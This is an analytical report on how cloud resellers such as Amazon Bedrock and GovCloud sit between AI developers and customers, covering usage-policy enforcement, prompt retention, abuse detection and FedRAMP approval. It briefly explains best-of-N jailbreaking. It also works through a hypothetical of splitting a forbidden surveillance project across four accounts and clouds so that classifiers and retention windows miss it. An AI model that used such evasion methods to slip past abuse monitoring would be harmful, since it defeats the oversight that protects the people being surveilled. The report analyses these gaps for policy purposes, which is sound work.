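# Cloud resellers and the control of how frontier AI models are used

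## How a frontier model reaches users through someone else's cloud

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available. A few companies train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and each of these developers publishes a usage policy, a written list of what customers may not do with its models. Some customers buy access directly from the developer. Many others buy it through a cloud provider, a company that runs software for customers on its own servers, or through a contractor that has built the model into its own product. The main cloud providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which is also a developer. Any company that sells access to another company's model is a reseller. Government agencies rely heavily on resellers because buying from a supplier that has already passed their security and purchasing checks is easier than bringing in a new one.

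A cloud reseller stands between the developer that wrote a model's usage rules and the customer who has to follow them. Whether the rules are enforced depends on practical matters, such as whose computers run the model and who can close an account. They also determine whom a government can effectively pressure when it dislikes a developer's rules or wants to impose its own.

### One prompt, four routes

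A model consists of the billions of numbers that training produces, called weights, and the software that runs them. Anyone with a copy of both and enough suitable hardware can use the model to answer prompts without the developer's help. An analyst in a government agency might paste several thousand social-media posts into a model and ask which of the writers are likely to attend a protest. The developer might well forbid this as surveillance.

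On the developer's own service, the analyst uses the developer's app, or the agency's software sends the request to the developer over the internet. The agency accepted the usage policy when it signed the developer's contract. The developer operates the servers that hold the weights, keeps the log of prompts and answers for as long as its contract allows, and can run automated checks over them. A cloud company is often involved even here, because developers commonly rent computing power on a large scale, as Heim, Fist and colleagues observed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). Amazon or Google may own the building and the chips, but the developer renting them decides what runs on the machines.

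A model marketplace is a cloud service that offers models from several developers under one account. Amazon's is Bedrock, Google's is Vertex AI and Microsoft's is Foundry. The agency has its account with the cloud provider, which bills it and usually attaches the developer's terms to its own. On Bedrock, the prompt goes to a copy of the model that Amazon runs. According to *Data protection*, a page in the manual of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, Amazon copies the developer's software into accounts operated by the Bedrock team, one for each developer in each region. The developer can't access those accounts, so it doesn't see the logs or the prompts. The question about the protest would pass through Amazon's abuse detection, and the developer might never learn of it. Another marketplace could work differently, for instance by handling only the account and the bill while the model stays on the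 developer's servers.

A government cloud is a set of data centres that a cloud provider keeps apart from its commercial ones. It works much as a marketplace does, but with tighter access rules and more paperwork. A US agency normally needs a service approved under FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services. The Pentagon adds its own grades, called impact levels, for how sensitive the data may be. The agency often signs with a distributor or a large contractor, which has a contract with the cloud provider, which has another with the developer. A term in the developer's usage policy binds the agency only if every contract in that chain includes it. The log of the protest question is stored in the government cloud, which the developer's staff ordinarily cannot access.

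Data centres for secret work have no connection to the public internet. Someone has to bring the weights in through a controlled transfer, and the prompts, answers and logs then stay inside. The people who run the servers have security clearances and may work for a cloud provider, a contractor or the agency. The analyst may not know which model is answering, since an integrator such as Palantir, which builds data-analysis software for armies and intelligence services, can build the model into its own product. The agency's contract may then be with the integrator. The developer learns about the protest question only if someone inside reports it, or if its contract lets its own cleared staff work there.

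### Who can do what

Four powers matter for control over a model's use: setting the terms of use, seeing how the model is used, stopping that use, and changing the model. Changing the model covers retraining it, adding filters around it, and replacing it with a newer version. These powers are usually divided as follows, although a particular contract can change any of the entries.

| Route | Setting the terms | Seeing the use | Stopping the use | Changing the model |
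|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Marketplace, on Amazon's design | Developer and cloud provider | Cloud provider | Cloud provider; the developer can withdraw the model | Developer supplies versions, cloud provider installs them |
| Government cloud | Developer, resellers and agency, by negotiation | Agency, and the cloud provider as far as the contract allows | Cloud provider or reseller; the developer through them | As in a marketplace, with security approval first |
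| Network cut off from the internet | Developer, resellers and agency, by negotiation | Agency and cleared operators | Agency and cleared operators | Developer supplies versions, people inside install them |

The developer keeps some say over the terms on every route, at least on paper, but it can lose sight of how its model is used as early as the marketplace, which makes its remaining powers hard to use precisely. If it suspects a breach on a marketplace, it can withdraw the model, which cuts off every customer there, or ask the cloud provider to close one account, if it knows which one. On a cut-off network, the developer can't withdraw the model remotely, because the copy inside keeps running until someone inside deletes it. It can still go to court over the contract or withhold the next version. Withholding is a real threat when models become outdated within months, but it doesn't stop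 misuse of the version the customer already has.

Training is a partial exception, because trained behavior is stored in the model's weights. If a developer has trained a model to refuse the protest question, the model will tend to refuse it on a secret network too. Filters that the developer runs as separate software may not be moved with the model. A developer that expects not to see how its model is used therefore has a reason to train its rules into the model, which gives customers who dislike those rules a reason to ask for a different version.

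### How much business goes through the clouds

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows that cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports total revenue of $16.286 billion for the half-year, so about $7.8 billion came through cloud marketplaces. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙), a Chinese-language account of what Reuters found in a draft of the filing, gives the share as 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, counting sales through Amazon and Google. Most of the shift had therefore happened by 2025, and the share has hardly changed since then, even though revenue has multiplied.

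These percentages are a little high because Anthropic counts the full price that a cloud customer pays as its own revenue and books the cloud provider's cut as a marketing cost. In 2025 that cut was about $351 million on sales of about $2.16 billion, or 16%, according to a Reuters calculation relayed by 龙. Subtracting the cut from both cloud sales and total revenue lowers the 2025 share from 47% to about 43%. Revenue is also a rough measure of use, since the same prompt is priced differently under a flat subscription and a metered contract. The figure shouldn't be generalized to other developers. When Google sells its own models through its own cloud, for example, no third party is involved.

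The resellers are also Anthropic's suppliers. Its computing commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft come to at least $269 billion, by Rijo's count, and Amazon and Google also own stakes in it. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) notes that Anthropic has at times wanted more computing power than cloud providers would sell it. Its contracts can also oblige it to pay for capacity it does not use, while much of its revenue comes from customers with no long-term commitment. The cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and Anthropic warned investors that this could affect how those companies allocate computing power and how hard they promote its models. A developer in that position will probably hesitate to quarrel with a cloud provider over one customer's conduct. The dependence is mutual, however. Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic,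 by EconoTimes' tally, and would hurt itself by driving the company off its platform.

### The middleman as a choke point

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) used the term "weaponized interdependence" for positions of this kind. They argue that businesses connect to whichever hub most others already use, because that is cheaper and more useful, until a few hubs handle most of the traffic and become very hard to avoid. A state with legal authority over a hub can then use it in two ways, even if nobody planned it as an instrument of power. It can collect the information that flows through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few watchers can observe everyone. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

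Their main example is SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it, and the United States and its allies, acting together, could watch the traffic and shut a country's banks out. To use a hub this way, a state needs legal authority over it as well as domestic laws and institutions that let the state give the order. Farrell and Newman judged that the United States could compel internet companies to hand over information but had no comparable means of making them cut other countries off.

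The two effects correspond to two of the four powers, seeing the use and stopping it. A cloud provider has more control than SWIFT in one respect, because it holds a working copy of the product as well as the connection to the customer. Farrell and Newman wrote about states that use the company at the hub as a tool. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defined weaponized interdependence more loosely, as a condition in which any "actor" can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. That definition also covers a cloud company that cuts off a customer on its own initiative.

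Heim and colleagues proposed using the same position for regulation. Compute providers, the companies that supply computing power for AI, would take on four roles. As securers, they would protect the weights and customers' data from theft. As record keepers, they would hold basic information on who used how much computing power. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and whether their activities comply with the rules. As enforcers, they would restrict or refuse service to customers who break the rules. Airlines already do something similar when they check passengers' identities and deny boarding, as do banks under anti-money-laundering law.

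Two of these roles, record keeper and verifier, involve observing what customers do, and the enforcer can stop them. None of the four involves writing the rules, which come from a regulator or from company policy. The proposal also fits marketplaces only partly. Heim and colleagues had in mind companies that rent out raw computing power for very large jobs, and a footnote excludes ready-made model services from their definition, though it allows that the same roles could help there. The difference matters because a provider that reads nothing confidential can probably tell from billing records and hardware data whether a customer is training or running a model, and on what scale, but not that an analyst asked about a protest. Someone has to look at the prompts, by machine or by eye, to catch a breach of a usage policy, and Heim and colleagues designed their scheme largely to avoid that kind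 of intrusion.

### Ways round the middleman

One objection is that customers have alternatives. Farrell and Newman conceded in a footnote that their theory does not suit ordinary commodity markets, which have many suppliers and no shared network to join. They also recalled that Germany began developing wireless before the First World War because Britain controlled the undersea telegraph cables. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic's model, Claude, so a customer turned away by one can try another. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, seem to remove the middleman.

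The strength of this objection depends on who is blocking the use. It is strong against a single cloud company acting alone, at least for a commercial customer who can bear the cost of moving. If the developer objects to the use, changing clouds achieves little because the same usage policy applies on the next one, and the customer needs another developer's model. Changing developers is also possible. After falling out with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, the Pentagon announced in June 2026 that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off the company's models, Fortune (2026) reported. The figure is the Pentagon's own, and it doesn't show how well the replacements perform or why the remaining third was harder to move.

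Competition among cloud providers protects customers least against the US government. All three big providers are American, so a customer who switches between them stays under the same legal authority. That customer must rely on whatever limits US law sets on the orders officials can give. Moving to a foreign cloud might avoid this, and Heim and colleagues warned that AI work would move to more lenient countries unless governments adopted their scheme together.

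A developer that releases a model's weights openly gives up nearly all control over how the model is used. It can attach a licence, but it cannot see a copy running on someone else's machines or switch it off. In return for this freedom, the customer accepts whatever gap in ability remains between the best downloadable model and the best closed one, and has to find the hardware, which is considerable for a large model. Customers who rent that hardware depend on a cloud provider again, and the provider can measure how much computing they use and end their service.

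Agencies have the fewest alternative models on secret networks. There, an agency can switch only to a model that someone has already brought onto servers approved for that level of secrecy. Adding another model, even an open-weight one, means repeating the transfer and the security checks.

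## Amazon Bedrock: a cloud company applies the developers' rules

Amazon Bedrock offers models from at least ten developers, and Amazon runs them in accounts that the developers cannot access. Each developer's usage policy still applies to customers, but Amazon does most of the enforcement. Until June 2026, by its own description, Amazon did this without keeping anyone's prompts. It now keeps prompts sent to the most capable Claude models, because Anthropic made this a condition of supplying them.

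### How a usage policy binds a Bedrock customer

A developer that delivers a model to Amazon also provides the software for training and running it. Customers can therefore fine-tune some models on Bedrock by training them further on their own data. Under the AWS service terms in force in May 2026, the customer has exclusive use of the fine-tuned model, and the developer cannot access it.

The same terms make the developer's rules binding. Anyone who uses a third-party model on Bedrock thereby agrees to the contract listed for that model in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. For Claude, the seller is Anthropic, although Amazon sends the bill. The contract incorporates Anthropic's usage policy and its list of the countries it serves by reference, making both binding without reprinting them.

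On paper this gives Anthropic considerable power over a Bedrock customer. It can change the terms on 30 days' notice. Customers must answer its reasonable questions about who they are and how they use Claude, and it can suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking the usage policy. The wording refers to "Anthropic API keys", so it evidently comes from the contract for Anthropic's own service, where the company can see what its customers do. On Bedrock, Anthropic has to learn from someone else that a customer is worth questioning.

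Amazon itself sells several open-weight models on Bedrock, including Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Customers accept each model's public licence, as anyone downloading the weights would, and gpt-oss customers also accept a short usage policy.

Amazon also has its own responsible-AI policy, which AWS applies to all its AI services, including third-party models. The policy forbids violating people's privacy rights, for example through unlawful tracking or monitoring. Because that example specifies unlawful monitoring, a government agency with legal authority to monitor protesters might comply with Amazon's rule and still break a developer's rule against surveillance. Amazon would then be enforcing a stricter rule than its own against a customer, on another company's behalf.

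### Abuse detection without stored prompts

The April 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a fully automated system. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, check each prompt and answer for types of harm, such as incitement to violence, and label any they find with a level of confidence. Amazon then checks these labels for recurring behavior over time. It doesn't store prompts or answers, and no employee can read them. It reserves the right to share anonymized classifier statistics with the model's developer. The AWS service terms also let it tell a developer about a customer's use of the developer's model, but not disclose the content.

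When the labels suggest a violation, Amazon sends the customer an abuse report. According to AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications*, the report includes the identification numbers of a few sample prompts, and the customer should acknowledge it within 24 hours, investigate, fix the problem and report back. A customer that thinks no violation occurred should explain why, with examples of its prompts. Amazon can suspend the account of a customer that doesn't reply or won't comply.

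Much of this procedure depends on the customer's good faith. Bedrock's customer-side logging is off by default, so a customer that never turned it on may have only an identification number for a prompt whose text nobody kept. The procedure suits cases where a stranger has abused a company's chatbot, because the company wants to find the culprit. If the customer is the culprit, Amazon is asking it to investigate itself, and without stored text Amazon has little to check the reply against.

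### Thirty days of prompts

Amazon rewrote these rules twice in June 2026 and again in September. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded both June changes. On 1 June, Amazon gave itself the right to store Bedrock prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse. On 9 June, it limited storage to a list of models and added a right to review the text after detecting a potential violation. It also began requiring users of certain Anthropic models to consent to the transfer of their content to Anthropic.

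Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that day. In its launch announcement, AWS told customers that they had to opt into data sharing to use the model, and that their data would then leave Amazon's security boundary. Anthropic required that the data be stored for 30 days and be subject to human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) noted that developers of earlier models on Bedrock had never seen customers' data.

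The two companies described the arrangement differently. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the retained Bedrock data is stored inside AWS. Chris Farris, a cloud-security researcher writing for Securosis, suggested that both accounts could be true if Anthropic's classifiers and approved reviewers read the data while it stayed on Amazon's servers. Neither company had confirmed this in writing.

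Amazon dropped the sharing requirement on 1 September, when Fable 5.1 came out. ConductAtlas shows that Amazon removed the clause on transfers to Anthropic from the service terms the same day. Anthropic still required that people be able to review the prompts, but according to AWS, Amazon's own personnel would do this instead of Anthropic's, and the data would stay within Amazon's boundary.

The table gives the position in November 2026, from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and AWS's *Data retention*.

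| Models on Bedrock | What Amazon keeps | Who may read it | What the customer must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models released before Fable 5 | Nothing | Nobody | No new condition |
| OpenAI models, except four gpt-oss models | Traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days | Automated systems | Storage under the model's default setting |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Automated systems and Amazon staff | A setting that permits Amazon's review |

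Images that appear to show child sexual abuse are an exception on every model. Amazon may store and review them, and may report them to the authorities.

Amazon's documents are inconsistent about which Fable traffic its staff may read. On the abuse-detection page, AWS limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged, which fits the service terms. But on the data-retention page, it warns that it may review "any request". A customer with confidential files has to plan for the possibility that AWS will review any of its requests.

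Customers consent by changing a setting, called aws_review, for a whole account in one region or for a single project. Until they do, Bedrock rejects their requests to the Fable models. Even with the setting on, Amazon keeps nothing from models that don't require storage, such as Claude Opus 4.8. Farris complained that at the June launch, anyone with the right key could consent for a whole account before the security team knew the feature existed. Amazon now documents a rule that organizations can use to block the setting everywhere, but Farris wrote that the instructions weren't yet available at launch.

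Some customers can avoid storage altogether. In October, AWS told them that Anthropic managed eligibility for zero retention of Claude data and referred them to their Anthropic representative. By November, the documentation referred them to Amazon's account team instead and tied eligibility to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a programme Anthropic had announced in September. Amazon decides these requests "in coordination with the model provider", so the developer still has a say in which customers qualify.

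Anthropic's power to stop use on Bedrock is cruder. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic asked Amazon to cut off the model, citing a US export-control order. InfoQ reported that Amazon did so for all users.

### Microsoft, Google and a second Claude service at Amazon

The models under Anthropic's 30-day rule, which it calls Covered Models, include the Fable models and the Mythos models, which it supplies only to approved partners. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the rule applies on every cloud that sells them. On Google's marketplace, Vertex AI (called the Agent Platform in Anthropic's documents), customers must also switch retention on, and the retained data stays in Google Cloud. Anthropic gives no similar assurance about where the data is stored for Microsoft Foundry. It says that customers configure retention for each Azure subscription, and that a customer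 whose subscription has zero retention must create a separate subscription to use these models.

Microsoft runs its own scheme for the models that it sells itself, including OpenAI's. Microsoft's product terms and code of conduct govern their use. Its abuse monitoring can include review of prompts by Microsoft employees, though customers may apply for an exemption. According to Microsoft, only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply to modify the monitoring, and some advanced models have stricter criteria. Any customer can adjust how severe content must be before the filters block it, but switching the filters off requires approval. (Azure Government, the company's US government cloud, has separate monitoring arrangements.)

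Exemptions of this kind rely on knowing who the customer is instead of reading their prompts. This is sensible if large, well-documented customers rarely misuse models. But the customers most likely to escape monitoring are also those with the most staff and money, who could run a forbidden project on the largest scale.

Google doesn't need another company's help to monitor or stop the use of its Gemini models on its own cloud.

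Amazon also sells Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, which gives Anthropic full visibility into how customers use the model. Under terms that AWS published in May, these customers pay through Amazon but authorize it to pass their prompts to Anthropic, which processes them outside AWS in a location it chooses. Anthropic therefore sees their prompts, but not those of customers who buy the same model through Bedrock, although both groups pay through Amazon.

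### A forbidden project in four accounts

Suppose an investigations firm wants a list of people likely to attend a protest, and the developer's usage policy forbids such lists. The firm opens four Bedrock accounts. It uses one to extract names from public posts, another to estimate where each writer lives from mentions of shops and bus routes, a third to score the posts for political commitment, and the fourth to merge the results into one table. Extracting names and scoring opinions look like market research, and merging tables looks like office work.

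If the firm uses Claude Opus 4.8, Amazon's classifiers check each request and probably find nothing harmful in any of them. Amazon doesn't keep any text. It knows who pays for each account and how heavily each one uses the model, so it could link the accounts if they shared a payment card or belonged to one organization, but it has had no reason to try. Anthropic may receive anonymised statistics with no flags in them, and perhaps some usage information without content, so it can't tell that the project exists.

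With Fable 5.2, Amazon holds up to 30 days of text from all four accounts. A program that compared the accounts could find the same few thousand names in each. Amazon's documentation describes "offline" abuse detection on this stored text but doesn't specify whether it compares accounts. Amazon's staff will probably never look at the text unless something triggers a flag, and Anthropic still sees no prompts.

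The firm could easily make detection harder. It could wait a month between stages, by which time Amazon should have deleted the earlier text. It could also move account B to Google's marketplace. Amazon would then hold three parts of the project and Google one, while Anthropic, whose model the firm would be using on both clouds, would have none of the text.

If the firm had bought Claude directly from Anthropic, or through Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic would have the text from all four accounts. It could compare them, question the firm and suspend it.

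### Privacy against detection

Customers had practical reasons to value Amazon's old promise. InfoQ reported that it had got Bedrock through companies' legal reviews and security questionnaires. US hospitals need a specific contract with any company that handles their patient records. One commenter whose organization had such a contract with Amazon asked whether Anthropic would also offer one through Bedrock. European companies faced new data-protection paperwork because Anthropic would also process their data, and a German commenter called the June terms a "deal breaker".

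Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* is better evidence than a few Reddit comments, which don't show how many customers stayed away. It acknowledges that many enterprises, especially in regulated industries, found the storage requirement difficult. Anthropic had consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Some of these customers handle privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and strict rules govern who may see such material. The announcement also promotes a product, but Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate customers' dislike of its own policy.

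The September change answered the objections to Anthropic reading the data. It did less to address Farris's concern that US authorities could demand the data under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that covers data American companies hold abroad. Amazon is also an American company, so European customers had already accepted that risk when they chose Bedrock. But they had been protected because there were no stored prompts to hand over, and moving the review from Anthropic to Amazon doesn't restore that protection.

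Anthropic argues that storage is needed because some misuse shows up only when someone compares many requests. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt until one gets past the model's safeguards. It also cites state espionage and data-extortion campaigns, which can span multiple sessions and accounts. Sometimes the attacker uses login credentials stolen from a legitimate business, and only a change in that business's usual traffic reveals the theft.

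These examples support storage to different degrees. Amazon's older system could already count repeated flags without keeping any text, so it had some chance of noticing hundreds of versions of one harmful prompt. It was much less likely to notice a campaign of requests that each look innocent, like those from the four accounts above, because there would be no flags to count. The argument for storing all traffic, rather than only flagged traffic, depends on such cases. In its announcement, Anthropic cites "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" but doesn't say how many cases stored data has uncovered, on Bedrock or elsewhere, so outsiders can't yet compare the benefit with the loss of privacy.

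Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is Anthropic's attempt at a compromise. The customer can store its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, including work on cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. They send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

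This works well when the customer and the developer want the same thing. A bank wants to know if a thief is using its credentials, and it can tell an attack from a security test better than Anthropic can. But the system works badly when the customer's own management has approved the forbidden use. The investigations firm in the example would receive the warnings about its own project, and a government agency in the same position might decide that the use was lawful and carry on. It is also unclear how well the system could connect accounts belonging to different customers, because each customer keeps its own logs.

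Anthropic has kept some protection against this. It chooses which organizations are eligible, its usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply to them, and it may withdraw the arrangement if a customer misuses it. These checks depend on choosing customers well or catching a bad request as it arrives. Eligible customers can use the Fable models on Bedrock with no storage until 31 December 2026, so until then some of the largest and most sensitive users of Anthropic's strongest generally available models leave no stored text for anyone to compare.

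### Legitimate work that the filters block

Public agencies have a different complaint, that safeguards stop them from doing their jobs. *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*, a post on AWS's blog for public-sector customers, gives the examples of police analysts reading threatening messages and health workers processing notes from crisis calls. Their work involves violent or distressing material, and a filter can't distinguish the analyst from the person who wrote the threat. The post doesn't report how often this happens.

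A refusal can come from the model's own training or from Amazon's abuse detection, and a developer's policy may rule out the work even when the model would do it. When Fable 5 launched, AWS said that the weaker Opus 4.8 would answer prompts that Fable 5's additional safeguards flagged as harmful in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health. Anthropic doesn't need to see a Bedrock customer's prompts for this to work, but nobody at Anthropic can review a refused request and correct a mistake. A human reviewer could often recognize a police file, so an agency that insists on complete privacy gives up one way of getting wrongly blocked work through.

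Amazon can't waive another developer's policy. Its post advises agencies to check whether the developer permits their intended use before they start working with a model, and it warns that developers commonly restrict surveillance, facial recognition and predictive policing. Some of these limits are absolute, while others allow exceptions that the agency must request from the developer. The agency then has to describe its work to the developer, which Bedrock otherwise prevents from seeing it.

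Amazon also suggests testing several models on a sample of the agency's own files and measuring how often each one refuses. This is reasonable advice for a crisis service whose notes keep triggering a filter. The same test also lets an agency look for the developer with the loosest rules without leaving Bedrock.

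## FedRAMP: the security approval that decides which models agencies can use

Before a federal agency can compare models on Bedrock, it needs permission to put its data there. The main hurdle is FedRAMP, which is mandatory for every federal agency. FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, reported that in August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all lacked a FedRAMP approval of their own. Anthropic and OpenAI had just offered agencies their models for $1 for a year, but agencies that needed a FedRAMP approval still had to reach the models through another company's approved cloud.

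### How a service gets approved

The company offering the service first draws a boundary around the parts of its system that FedRAMP will examine. Under a rulebook that took effect in June 2026, the boundary includes everything likely to store, process or transmit federal customers' data, and anything else that could affect that data's security. According to Schellman, which carries out FedRAMP assessments, the company can leave out the rest but must disclose any uncertified outside service it relies on and explain how it offsets the risk. On a model marketplace, the boundary includes the servers that run the model, but it includes the developer's own systems only if prompts are sent there.

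The company then has to meet a long list of security requirements, called controls, from a catalogue published by NIST, the US standards agency. These include controls on who can log in and how the system encrypts data. The list is longer for systems where a breach could do more harm. FedRAMP used to have three levels, Low, Moderate and High. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that the new rules rename these Classes B, C and D, add an entry-level Class A, and call the approval a "certification" instead of an "authorization". Companies still use both sets of names.

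An outside assessor checks the evidence, then rechecks it every year. The company under assessment hires and pays the assessor, which is a potential conflict of interest. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit.”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), a ProPublica investigation, examines this conflict mainly through GCC High, a Microsoft cloud product for sensitive government data. In late 2024, government reviewers reported that they lacked confidence in the product's security because Microsoft had never fully explained how it protected data moving between servers. FedRAMP approved it anyway. The approval is therefore weaker proof of security than its paperwork suggests, but a service still needs it.

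Even after FedRAMP certifies a cloud service, each agency must issue its own authority to operate before using it, according to AWS's *Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*. This is a formal decision to accept the risks of the agency's own system, including any cloud service in it. The agency can reuse the evidence from the original assessment, and FedRAMP lists certified services in a public marketplace. An agency may demand extra security measures from a certified company only if it can show a need and tells FedRAMP. One assessment can therefore help a company sell to the whole civilian government, which makes an existing approval very valuable.

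The Pentagon builds its impact levels on FedRAMP. Amazon's ordinary US data centres have Class C certification, which corresponds to impact level 2, for the least sensitive data. GovCloud, Amazon's government cloud for unclassified work, has Class D and also covers levels 4 and 5. Level 6, for secret data, requires a separate set of data centres.

### How Claude got in through Amazon

Bedrock itself received FedRAMP High approval in GovCloud on 1 August 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku became available there on 31 October, according to AWS's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku models are now available* (2024), but were not yet approved for High workloads. Their approval came 204 days later, on 23 May 2025, and also covered two of Meta's Llama models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025). On 11 June, Anthropic's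 *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) announced that agencies could use Claude for FedRAMP High work and at impact levels 4 and 5.

Anthropic's *Claude for government* explains that FedRAMP certifies cloud services, and that models are software components that run inside them. Claude itself therefore has no FedRAMP approval. This distinction gives agencies little freedom in practice, because Amazon clears models for Bedrock one at a time and publishes a list of those that have passed.

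Amazon could offer Anthropic an existing authorization boundary, set of controls and assessment through GovCloud, which had handled sensitive government data since 2011. To get its own approval, Anthropic would have had to build and document a comparable environment. Under the rules of the time, it would also have needed an agency to sponsor it before it could join the queue. A new supplier could easily get stuck at that step, since agencies have little reason to sponsor a service they can't yet use.

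Anthropic still depends on other companies' approvals. Its Claude for Government app runs inside Palantir's FedRAMP boundary, and FedRAMP's marketplace lists it under Palantir's name. Agencies can also use Claude at the High level on Google's Vertex AI, but they have to go through Bedrock for impact level 5. Anthropic's ordinary business product, Claude Enterprise, and its own programming interface have no FedRAMP approval.

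Entering this way costs the developer sight of its customers, as it does on commercial Bedrock. AWS promises GovCloud customers that its own operators can't access prompts or answers while a model is running either. Claude Platform on AWS, the service that does let Anthropic see prompts, isn't FedRAMP-approved. A federal agency that needs approval and wants to buy through Amazon therefore has to use the version that hides its prompts from Anthropic. (Amazon's promise covers less for Claude Fable 5.1, because Anthropic's rule on storing and reviewing prompts applies in GovCloud too.)

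The developer also has to compete with other models on the same platform. Amazon offers Claude in GovCloud alongside models from OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA, as well as its own Nova models, and it advertises how easy it is to switch between them. Agencies can change models without vetting a new supplier, whether because a model has stopped working or because they dislike its developer's usage policy.

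Anthropic keeps its contract terms in Amazon's GovCloud. To use Claude Opus 4.8 there, a customer must first accept the licence in a linked account on Amazon's commercial cloud, according to AI Radar, a site that produces machine summaries of Amazon's announcements.

### Adding a new model

Companies constantly change their approved services, and FedRAMP used to make them ask permission before any significant change. In February 2026 it began letting them notify agencies instead. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) described the old requirement as one of the largest incentives to build separate government versions of cloud services, since a company could improve its commercial version without asking anyone. When drafting the change, FedRAMP had also argued that no single agency should block improvements that other agencies might use.

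The amount of notice now depends on the kind of change. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) gives the following rules.

| Kind of change | Example | Notice to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary security patches | None |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Within 10 business days after the change |
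| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that sends federal data to a new outside service, or trains on that data | At least 30 business days before, with final plans 10 business days before and further notices afterwards |

Moving a service to a higher class still requires a new assessment. Services approved under the older rules must follow the new ones from January 2027, with a grace period until June.

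A cloud provider can thus add a model and tell agencies up to two weeks later. This makes sense if the only concern is the security of the service, because the servers, login checks and encryption stay the same. But the model's behavior may change a great deal. A new version can refuse requests that the old one answered, or be much better at breaking into computers, and neither difference alone would put the change in the transformative category.

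In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 came with a requirement to share prompts with its developer. In GovCloud, that would probably have counted as a transformative change, and it would have sent federal data to a company with no FedRAMP approval. AWS (2026) announced Fable 5.1 for GovCloud on 1 September, the day Amazon dropped the sharing requirement. The announcement doesn't connect the two, but the model probably couldn't have entered GovCloud easily on the earlier terms.

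Agencies using Amazon's GovCloud waited 33 days for Claude Opus 4.8. AI Radar shows that Amazon released it commercially on 28 May 2026 and in GovCloud on 30 June. AWS (2026) also reported the model's arrival in its newsletter for the second half of June. Fable 5.1 reached GovCloud with no delay, and by 9 September it was also in Claude for Government.

These figures measure when a model became available in GovCloud, which isn't always when it was approved for the most sensitive work. Amazon publishes the two facts separately, and its GovCloud announcement for Fable 5.1 mentions only availability. The gap between availability and approval was 204 days for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but AWS's *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2025) announced both at once. An agency that requires approval could therefore wait longer than 33 days. FedRAMP didn't necessarily cause the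 wait, because Amazon also had to install Opus 4.8 and find hardware to run it, and the change process that FedRAMP opened in February no longer required Amazon to ask first.

### The 20x route

In March 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing and runs FedRAMP, announced a faster route to approval called FedRAMP 20x. It relies more on automated checks of how a service is working and less on written descriptions of its security. It also removes the need for an agency sponsor, the requirement that most favored companies already in the government market.

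That August, GSA (2025) gave priority to conversational AI tools that federal workers would use routinely. To qualify, a tool had to be in demand among agencies, be available through GSA's main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, and be able to meet the pilot's requirements within two months. FedRAMP put OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise first on the list and expected it to complete a Low approval by early November 2025. The first three AI approvals were still pending at the end of December, when GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) reported that they were expected in January.

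OpenAI got further in the spring, when it announced a Moderate approval on 27 April 2026 for ChatGPT Enterprise and its programming interface (OpenAI, 2026). The approval included GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's most powerful model. Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that GPT-5.6 had been added by 4 August.

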